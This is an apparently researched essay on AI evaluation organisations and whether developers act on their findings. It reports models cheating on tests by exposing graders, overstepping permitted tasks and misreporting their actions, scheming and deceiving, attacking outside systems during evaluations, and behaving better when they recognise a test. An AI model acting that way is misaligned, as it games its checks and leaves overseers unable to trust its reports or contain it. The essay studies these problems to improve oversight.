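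Part of the argument is that evaluations depend on regulations that do not exist. Apollo Research had published the assumptions behind its work, and the first two were that regulations require independent external audits and require action after a concerning result. The adviser replied that no such regulation exists and found it astonishing that people worked on evaluations instead of campaigning for one. The adviser also knew of no external evaluation that had forced a company to delay or restrict a model.

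Several readers replied that regulations do exist. One listed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea, and another pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice requires external evaluations. These replies are correct but only partly answer the objection, because Apollo's theory depends on a law that requires both an outside audit and a response to it. SB 53 requires neither, so the adviser was nearly right about American law. But the adviser was too dismissive of European law, because the Code comes closest to requiring both, at least for companies that sign it.

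The adviser also believes that evaluations take attention and resources from the campaign for such laws. Readers answered that evaluations make the laws easier to pass. Legislators need a way to enforce limits on AI companies, and if evaluators already work with those companies voluntarily, a law only has to make the arrangement compulsory. One reader thought the alternative, creating a broad regulator and letting it work out the technical details later, would take more political will and could produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

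The American state laws fit this reply, since they require safety frameworks that companies and evaluators had already developed. They also lend some support to a milder version of the adviser's complaint. The laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, which companies can accept far more easily than a ban on dangerous systems. Evaluators who need good relations with developers may prefer such rules, and the adviser claims that evaluators' incentives sometimes put them on the companies' side against regulation. One sympathetic reader found this claim plausible but noted that the post had not demonstrated it.

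The adviser's alternative to evaluations is advocacy, not mitigation research. In the post, the adviser urges people and funders to support ControlAI or similar groups, which inform lawmakers and the public about extinction risk and the case for banning superintelligence. The adviser says that ControlAI now rarely mentions the evaluation organisations' results and tends to cite Palisade Research's report on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's blackmail results. Both are propensity evaluations, so the campaign still relies on evaluators, though different ones.

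Another reader, who thought the post overstated its case, gave a separate reason to think evaluations do harm. Evaluators often see their work as neutral reporting of facts. But if they tell a politician that a model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, the politician may relax, and may later wish that someone had pushed harder. This reader thought it could be more cooperative to share selectively the information that makes people take AI seriously, but admitted that this reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions. Selective sharing would also defeat itself fairly quickly, because once politicians learned that evaluators withheld reassuring results, they would have good reason to discount the alarming ones.

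### Who has to prove what

The adviser also objects to where evaluators place the burden of proof. Leading AI experts have warned of human extinction but disagree widely about how likely it is and how to prevent it. Given this, the adviser argues, companies should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody outside the company shows that a particular system is dangerous. This objection is almost as old as the evaluation organisations. In its index *AI Evaluations*, the forum LessWrong lists a post from April 2023 under a title calling for companies to prove their models safe rather than expect auditors to prove them dangerous.

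Failing to find a danger is weak evidence that a system is safe, so outside testers can prove danger much more easily than safety. This supports the objection. AISI acknowledges this limit, and the adviser quotes its statement that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

A reader replied that evaluators were not the ones who put the burden of proof on the public. In common-law countries an activity is generally legal until legislators restrict it, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade them. The reader compared AI with medicines in the United States, which companies could once sell without proving anything about them. Regulation tightened over several decades, and in 1962, after a public scandal, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The reader thought the earlier, weaker laws had prepared the way for this requirement,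 and hoped evaluations would do the same for AI regulation.

Shifting the burden of proof to companies would probably increase the demand for evaluators, so the adviser could be right about who should bear it without there being too many evaluators. A company that had to prove its model safe would need far more testing than companies do now, and a regulator would need people able to find errors in the proof. Requiring drug companies to prove their claims did not reduce the number of clinical trials. The shift would also change who pays for evaluations and what happens when the results are unclear. The exception to the increase in demand would be an outright ban on developing such systems, which is what the adviser ultimately wants.

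### Independence from the companies

Finally, the adviser argues that organisations such as METR are not independent of the companies they test. Companies decide whether evaluators get access to a model, when they get it and what they may disclose. The adviser quotes METR's chief executive, who told an interviewer that she would not describe METR's work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no formal authority to raise an alarm. Unnamed insiders also told the adviser that they could not publicly criticise AI companies without losing access to their models.

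The adviser also objects to evaluators' personal ties to AI companies, arguing that people with friends and career prospects at the companies will share their blind spots and may avoid criticism that could hurt their chances of a future job. METR's chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several of AISI's leaders came from the same companies. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, which the adviser believes uses interpretability to make AI more capable.

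Readers objected that financial regulators also hire from the firms they regulate, because few other people understand the business. They wanted the adviser to criticise particular decisions instead of associations. One was especially annoyed that the post mentioned that the head of safety at the American institute had been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive nine years earlier. The adviser answered that companies conceal a lot, so outsiders have to use indirect evidence, which can make a conflict of interest seem more likely without proving it. Another reader agreed that evaluators and developers belong to one social circle and wanted a competent group from outside it to start testing models.

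The point about access is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, regardless of its staff's personal ties. The terms of access have improved since the post appeared, especially METR's at Anthropic, but the companies still choose their own evaluators.

The obvious remedies are legally guaranteed access, funding that does not come from AI developers, and evaluators with no ties to them. None of these requires fewer evaluators, and the last requires new ones. An additional evaluator who is independently funded may be more useful than another at an organisation with close ties to a developer.

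### Do public benchmarks speed up AI development?

Some critics believe that evaluations make AI advance faster. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Guthmann (2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether measuring what models can do has positive expected value. The benefits he listed included better forecasts, help with choosing which defences to build, and tools for verifying an international treaty. He listed faster development as one of the downsides, and he doubted that an evaluation score would create much political pressure.

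In the replies, Michael Dickens called faster development the biggest downside by far. He suggested that benchmarks could speed it up by making progress easier to see, which attracts investment, and by helping companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Nick Laing added that a clear target and a ranking encourage companies to race for first place. He thought benchmarking probably does more harm than good unless it contributes to a slowdown or a change in policy, which he considered unlikely.

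The forum post *What's the deal with evals*, from early 2025, combines this objection with a complaint about funders. It calls the case for dangerous-capability evaluations coherent, but doubts the premise that careful measurement would win a public argument better than vague impressions do. It also argues that each new chart encourages companies to raise their scores, and concludes that a charity should pay for an evaluation only if it helps defence more than development and companies would not have built it anyway. A commenter suspected that funders like evaluations because AI companies like them too, and because evaluations give funders something concrete to point to, which theoretical research and policy work often do not.

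The author's two objections can't both apply fully to the same benchmark. If companies would have built the benchmark anyway, a charity that pays for it wastes money but hardly speeds them up. If they wouldn't have, the charity may speed them up, but it doesn't duplicate their work.

The defence of publishing results goes back to ARC Evals. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that sharing such information significantly improves society's ability to handle AI risks. He encouraged the team to publish more, though he acknowledged the question was hard and that many of his readers disagreed.

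Others have argued since then that companies already have private benchmarks, so a public one mainly informs everybody else. A single benchmark also covers only a small part of a subject, which limits its use for training. One defender thought another benchmark was extremely unlikely to significantly change the pace of progress, because companies have plenty of other ways to find their models' weaknesses. The same person thought capability benchmarks do good, but conceded that building them is probably not the most effective project for someone who wants to do safety work.

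Neither side estimates how much a benchmark speeds up development, so the size of the effect is a guess. It is somewhat easier to say which evaluations could have this effect. One commenter who builds tests as a hobby pointed out that a higher score is dangerous on some tests and desirable on others. A model must learn to deceive the other players to do better at one of his games. Training a model to do better on another test makes it safer, because it must stop inventing facts.

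The objection applies most to tests of general ability and autonomy, because companies can sell those abilities. In Arb Research's review, 52 of the 183 evaluation papers and posts (28%) were about general capabilities, autonomy or progress towards human-level AI. Developers have much less commercial incentive to improve a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and they have good reasons to remove or block it. Automated AI research is the hardest case, because a benchmark for it gives the public warning of one of the most consequential abilities a model could have, but also gives developers a target they badly want to reach. Evaluators could make the benchmark less useful for building better models by keeping the tasks secret and publishing only the scores, although a rising score could still attract investors.

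### How many critics make the strict claim

None of the critics described here argues that the next person to join evaluations would do more good in mitigation research, and almost nobody else argues this publicly. The ControlAI adviser wants people to move into political advocacy, and Ngo wants more fundamental science. The defender of benchmarks did not name a better project. One reader of the adviser's post thought there was an almost unassailable case that the money spent on METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade Research or somewhere similar. But Palisade also tests models, so that money would have stayed in evaluations.

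In February 2023, before the field grew, Ryan Kidd asked on LessWrong whether more evaluation teams would be good, and he got four comments. The critical posts from 2025 and 2026 in the same index, such as "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims" and "Mainstream approach for alignment evals is a dead end", complain about methods and about how companies use the results. A post from 2024 complains that companies barely use external evaluators.

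Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about interpretability, governance research and black-box evaluations, which test a model without examining its internal workings. Those interviews are more than two years old, and experts can be excited about a subject without thinking that the next researcher should work on it. Researchers who would prefer evaluators to work on mitigation may also express that view only in private, to funders or in hiring decisions, where it would have more effect than in a forum post.

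## Have evaluation results changed what developers do?

Evaluation results have changed developers' decisions several times since 2025, almost always when the developer ran the tests itself. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had delayed one model and shelved another because of its own tests, and Anthropic had held back some launches. The ControlAI adviser wrote in early 2026 that no external evaluation had ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model, and that is still nearly true.

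### Seven decisions

The table uses OpenAI's two top ratings, High and Critical, and Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3.

| Date | Decision | Evidence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Mostly internal | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High for biology and chemistry | Mostly internal | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
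| February 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber | Mostly internal | Not ruled out | Safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI warns that Astra may be Critical for cyber | Internal tests and expert assessments | Not ruled out | Delay to some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber | Benchmarks and expert-led tests, run by OpenAI | Judged crossed | Delay, safeguards and restricted access |
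| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal | Below OpenAI's bar for behaviour | Release shelved |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Internal | Misuse filters below Anthropic's standard | Delay |

In the first three cases the companies acted without proof of danger. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its rating of ChatGPT agent and described the GPT-5.3-Codex rating as a precaution. These cases are a partial answer to the complaint that evaluators make the public prove a model dangerous, because the companies applied protections when they could not show that a model fell below a threshold.

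The protections were a fairly small burden, though, and the companies released all three models. They had also prepared. OpenAI had described its biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High for cyber. The evaluations therefore helped the companies decide when to switch on safeguards that were more or less ready. These cases don't show whether either company would delay a release to develop safeguards it lacked.

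A company can also delay a release to make time for testing, before it has any results. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, to run more safety tests (PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces his post). A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so OpenAI had more reason than usual to finish the tests first.

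### How OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and used fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that were not part of the test.

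Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI still had to exercise judgement, because its definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine. It could have argued that three systems were too few, but it moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days.

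Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, delayed parts of its development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards on the version for ordinary users could block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also trained the model to resist misuse. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

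*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos to selected companies because the model could exploit the flaws it found, according to MacRumors (2026). Whether that makes Anthropic first depends on whether withholding a finished model counts as slowing it.

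OpenAI based its first warning on internal evaluations and expert assessments, with little involvement from outside evaluators. It promised in the same announcement that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model later. They could confirm or dispute OpenAI's judgement, but only after OpenAI had acted.

### Pauses that followed incidents

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the preliminary evidence from Astra's tests and the attack on Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that attack, so the reasons were separate, and either might have been enough to cause the slowdown.

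The attack led directly to several of the measures. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and restarted the largest on 28 August. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). None of the evaluation results in the table led to anything as drastic as deactivating a model.

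OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, this time after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are evidence against the theory that a developer runs a scheduled test, sees that a model has crossed a threshold, and stops. But the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Its designers wanted to measure a capability, but it also exposed a dangerous propensity.

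OpenAI later based a propensity test on the attack. It took ExploitGym's hardest tasks, added decoy targets, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

At a rate of 56%, the chance that five independent tests would all miss the behaviour is 0.44^5, or about 1.6%. OpenAI could therefore have found the problem before July with a handful of runs if one person had thought of adding decoys, though that is much easier to say with hindsight. More people running the existing capability tests would probably not have helped.

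Astra's clean record is harder to interpret because OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. OpenAI also said the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but had not applied them to its own experiments.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, 27 days after calling the previous version its most aligned model to date. The new model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor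 on two safety evaluations.

This is the clearest public case of an evaluation stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, so it gave up something of commercial value. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, but this may have made it more likely to overstep. The tests measured what the model tends to do, and no capability threshold was involved. They compared the model with an earlier version rather than a fixed industry-wide standard.

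But OpenAI had strong reasons to be cautious that week. It had just paused training after a run of incidents, and its president was due at the White House the next day. The same scores might not have stopped the release a year earlier. The press reports don't name the two evaluations or give the passing scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed or failed badly. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, so OpenAI may still release a corrected version.

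OpenAI has made at least one behavioural test binding. It says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use the model internally. A rule set in advance is stronger than a decision made after seeing the scores, because nobody has to argue for giving up a valuable model that has failed.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once made a broader promise of the same kind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. This promise was easy to keep in the 2025 ASL-3 decision because the safeguards were ready, and it would have been harder to keep if a model had crossed a threshold before they were finished.

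Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Beth Barnes had hoped in 2023 that if-then commitments would relieve such competitive pressure. Anthropic instead dropped its commitment while the pressure continued, which is some of the best evidence against relying on voluntary thresholds.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the role of outside evaluators. It covers publishing risk reports, choosing external reviewers, giving them access and deciding what their reviews should contain. Reviewers can therefore criticise Anthropic's reasoning more fully than before, but a bad review doesn't trigger the old obligation to pause.

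Anthropic still went on to pause the general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei wrote in November that the company had done so because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both decisions. The original pledge might well have required the same thing, but Anthropic now chooses when to pause and when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

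The six-week delay in the headlines was a separate decision from the release pause. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei called this a proactive step not prompted by any particular safety or security risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and protect its models from theft. By Amodei's account, only the release pause followed from a finding about safeguards.

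Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so whatever it held back, it still had new models to sell. The blog does accept that the schedule moved in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

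### What outside evaluators changed

The closest thing to an exception to the ControlAI adviser's claim dates from May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, said it had fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version instead. But developers make many intermediate versions that they never intend to release, and Anthropic had found related faults itself, so it might have done the same without Apollo.

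Outside testers have a better record of getting specific faults fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI's red team regularly tells companies about ways around their safeguards. OpenAI describes testing Astra for jailbreaks internally and externally, then making fixes, and it retests each new model against the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Jailbreaks are easy to act on because an engineer can reproduce one, change the filter and test again, and the company usually doesn't have to cancel a launch.

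METR's findings about the speed of Anthropic's research were much harder to turn into a fix. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that the main cause was AI helping to build AI. It warned that its estimate might overstate the acceleration, because the result may not extend to messier work that is hard to grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress.

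METR published this on 5 November. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised new safety measures within weeks. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The waiting period addresses the danger METR had described, that AI's contribution to its own development might compound.

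The dates don't support crediting METR with the training delay as well. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay on 26 October, ten days before METR's report came out, and Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September. METR's work could have influenced the company earlier, through the interviews and drafts. The waiting period is a more plausible effect, but a modest one, because Anthropic exempts safety and security research and decides for itself what qualifies.

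### Do the companies' reports support their conclusions?

The table includes only cases in which something changed. More often, a developer tests a model, concludes that it is below a threshold, and releases it. If some of those conclusions are wrong, the releases went ahead without delay and the errors don't appear in the table.

Independent reviewers have found the published reasoning weak. The 2025 LessWrong post "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims" argued that developers often reported strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results still implied safety, and that companies elicited too little of their models' ability. Redwood Research has made a similar criticism of alignment assessments, a different kind of test. METR is more confident and has seen more of the private evidence, so the other reviewers may be reacting partly to what companies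 left out.

Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration it found. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would help competitors go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

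Mowshowitz values the risk reports because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but he doubts that a law requiring them would achieve much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a determined company could easily satisfy the requirement without being candid. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. A reviewer with access to internal records could check whether a company's legal document matched its practice.

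### What another outside evaluator would add

Internal evaluations have a stronger record of changing what developers do than outside ones, partly because a developer's own staff can test a model before it is finished, compare it with its predecessor, and take the result to whoever decides on the release. Because they work for that person, however, they are easier to ignore. An outside evaluator is harder to silence but usually tests the model later and has no authority over the launch.

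Evaluators' authority over release decisions can matter more than their number, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose outside testers have a 20% chance of finding a serious problem that the developer missed, and the developer has a 25% chance of delaying the model in response. The chance of a useful delay is 5%. Adding enough evaluators to raise the first figure to 30% would increase that chance to 7.5%. A rule that raised the second figure to 75% would increase it to 15% without any more evaluators, and would triple the value of any who joined later. The calculation leaves out deterrence. A company may test more honestly when it knows that someone can contradict it, and a table of decisions would not show that effect.

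Funding for outside testing is already growing quickly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, several times AISI's annual budget.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to supply some of the authority that evaluations lack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks Congress for legislation that would include compulsory testing and embedded evaluators. Johnson reports that he also suggested letting the federal centre formerly called CAISI determine when a pause is warranted. Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause nine months earlier. Until such legislation passes, an additional outside evaluator will probably do the most good by trying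 to break safeguards, where companies already act on the findings, or by inventing behavioural tests that developers adopt as conditions of release.

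## Why do evaluators say there are still too few of them?

Evaluators say there are too few of them because companies and governments make important decisions when the relevant tests are weak, incomplete or missing. In November 2024 Apollo Research called this shortfall the "evals gap". It thought policymakers and companies overestimated how many good tests existed and underestimated how long new ones take to build. Apollo runs and sells evaluations, so it would gain from the extra spending it recommended. Evidence from 2026 supports much of its argument, but hiring more evaluators may not solve some of the problems it described.

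### Apollo's argument

Some of the tests that laws and company frameworks relied on did not exist in 2024. Apollo thought the existing tests covered only a few of the ways a model could cause harm, so it called them spot checks and warned against treating them as a thorough assessment. Apollo reported that developers, government institutes and academics agreed, but it based this on its own conversations, not a survey.

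Building a good suite of tests can take a small research team several months. Apollo estimated that running finished tests is perhaps 10% of the total work, so a customer who pays only for test runs covers a small part of the cost. The results can also be hard to use. Apollo struggled to turn notable results from its tests of OpenAI's o1-preview into firm recommendations, because nobody had defined clear capability thresholds and Apollo could not be sure it had brought out the model's full ability.

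Apollo knew of no reliable way to measure how hard a tester had tried, or to put an upper limit on what a model might do with more effort. It compared the problem to jailbreaking. Developers look for jailbreaks before a release, but users had found new ones within hours or days of almost every recent launch. A few evaluators with limited time are at a similar disadvantage when they look for dangerous capabilities.

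Apollo expected the gap to widen as models improved. A more capable model can do more things, so there is more to test, and the tests take longer to build because short questions can't measure an agent that works for hours. The developer also has more reason to dispute a bad result once it can delay a product worth billions, so the evidence has to be better.

Apollo did not say how many evaluators would be enough, and the number is hard to estimate. Suppose each threat scenario needs its own suite, each suite takes four people three months (one FTE-year), and good coverage means ten scenarios in each of six risk areas. Building all 60 suites would take 60 FTE-years. If models outgrow each suite within a year, 60 people would have to keep rebuilding them. With 100 scenarios in each area, that rises to 600 people. Nobody knows how many scenarios are enough, so the need for evaluators has no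 obvious upper limit.

Safeguards and alignment methods also fall short of what safety would require, and Apollo did not try to show that the gap in evaluations was more urgent.

### Would more people help?

Apollo wrote that more resources, people and time could solve all these problems. When it posted the essay on a forum, one reader asked how anyone could be sure that effective evaluations were possible even in principle, and suspected wishful thinking.

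Another reader made the objection more precise, arguing that testers would need a basic science of AI, which does not exist, to prove with black-box tests that no future method could bring out a given ability in a model. This reader expected a larger and better field to produce more reliable tests, a library of the best prompting and fine-tuning methods, and good data on how quickly those methods improve. Experts could then judge that a catastrophe was improbable enough to accept. The reader thought this would be worth having but would not solve the elicitation problem.

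A reply in defence of the essay conceded that strict guarantees were out of reach and proposed forecasts instead. A team might record that it spent $1 million and ten person-years on bringing out a model's abilities, then predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much effort would achieve. If the upper end of the predicted range crossed a limit the developer had agreed to in advance, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The reply compared the work this would require with the work of getting from the first transformer (the design behind today's language models) to GPT-3.5, which took a lot of people and money but mostly continued what researchers were already doing.

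A third reader thought the investment would be useful either way. Evaluators can forecast abilities if they rise predictably with effort, and if they don't, that is a reason to develop AI more cautiously. But the second outcome helps only if developers accept unpredictability as a reason to slow down, and evaluators could spend years on forecasts that fail.

The objection seems right about proofs that a model is safe. It is much weaker against tests that look for danger, because a single success is enough to show it. Forecasts fall somewhere in between and require tests hard enough that the best models still fail some of them.

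### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's time-horizon tests, probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, show how quickly models can outgrow a test. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. To estimate it reliably, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including long ones that the model often fails.

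In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed or changed 68 of the original tasks, or 40%, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The extra work made the results more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. The improvement did not last long. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

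In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended mostly on how it scored these attempts.

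| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may well be right, but its own test was too uncertain to support that conclusion, so although it is an independent evaluator, it had to rely partly on OpenAI's figures.

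The poor measurement would have been more useful if OpenAI had promised extra precautions whenever the upper end of the range passed 24 hours, because all three treatments would have triggered them. Part of the evals gap therefore comes from developers waiting for evidence of danger before they act. A developer that takes precautions when the danger is uncertain can decide with weaker tests, and has its own reason to pay for better ones.

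METR is working on a replacement suite, which it expects to be running on models within 6 to 18 months, according to its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, online in August 2026. Models will keep improving in the meantime. By METR's January figures, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and faster since 2024. At the slower rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 42 hours after 6 months and 290 hours after 18.

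A 290-hour task takes a person more than seven working weeks. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, paying three people to attempt each of 30 such tasks would cost about $2.6 million, and some attempts would fail. METR could use estimates instead, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but the results would depend more on guesses.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of current tests, that models can recognise them, may be harder to fix with money. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) described models that searched for the script that would grade them and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Signs that a model knew it was in a test rose from 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it. Tests that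 a model recognises can therefore make it look safer than it is.

Those figures are from 2025, but METR raised the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about its test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported the behaviour. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. According to METR, a conventional test before release cannot determine whether that has happened, and evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Adding more evaluators with ordinary access would not solve this problem.

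### Faulty benchmarks and an ageing trial

SWE-bench shows how much skilled work a seemingly simple test can need. Engineers had already checked its programming problems by hand to produce a corrected version, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in that version that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set of 500, had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found serious faults in another set, SWE-bench Pro, as well.

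These faults can make a model look weaker, when a test rejects correct answers, or stronger, when the model has already seen the problem. A score affected by both errors is still unreliable, and finding them takes people who could have solved the problems themselves.

A different problem in biology is that the most convincing experiments are slow. The only randomised trial of novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials, had 153 participants and used models from mid-2025. It is the most direct evidence of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work, but developers have since released several generations of models.

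A trial of that size can also miss a large effect. Suppose researchers split the participants evenly and AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%. A standard statistical test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. A bigger trial would be more informative but would need more laboratory space, supervisors and time. Evaluators could shorten the delay by preparing the laboratory and recruiting participants before a new model arrives, but someone would have to pay the team while it waits.

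### Tests that reached real systems

In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, models under test reached the real systems of other organisations. Evaluators had long worried that a bad test would produce a misleading score, and now they also have to prevent the test from harming someone.

Dangerous-capability tests create some of the conditions for such an accident. To find out how well a model can attack a network, evaluators give it tools, tell it to attack and often remove its safeguards. The test environment must be realistic enough to measure the ability and closed enough to contain the model. A model that looks for shortcuts may also probe the barriers. In June, the only consequence of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was that METR could not get a reliable score. The following month, cheating by OpenAI's agents led to the attack on Hugging Face.

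Safe testing therefore needs security engineers who can isolate a network and check that it stays isolated. Somebody also has to watch the runs, be able to stop them quickly, and know whom to warn if a model gets out of the network. A researcher who writes excellent test questions may have none of these skills.

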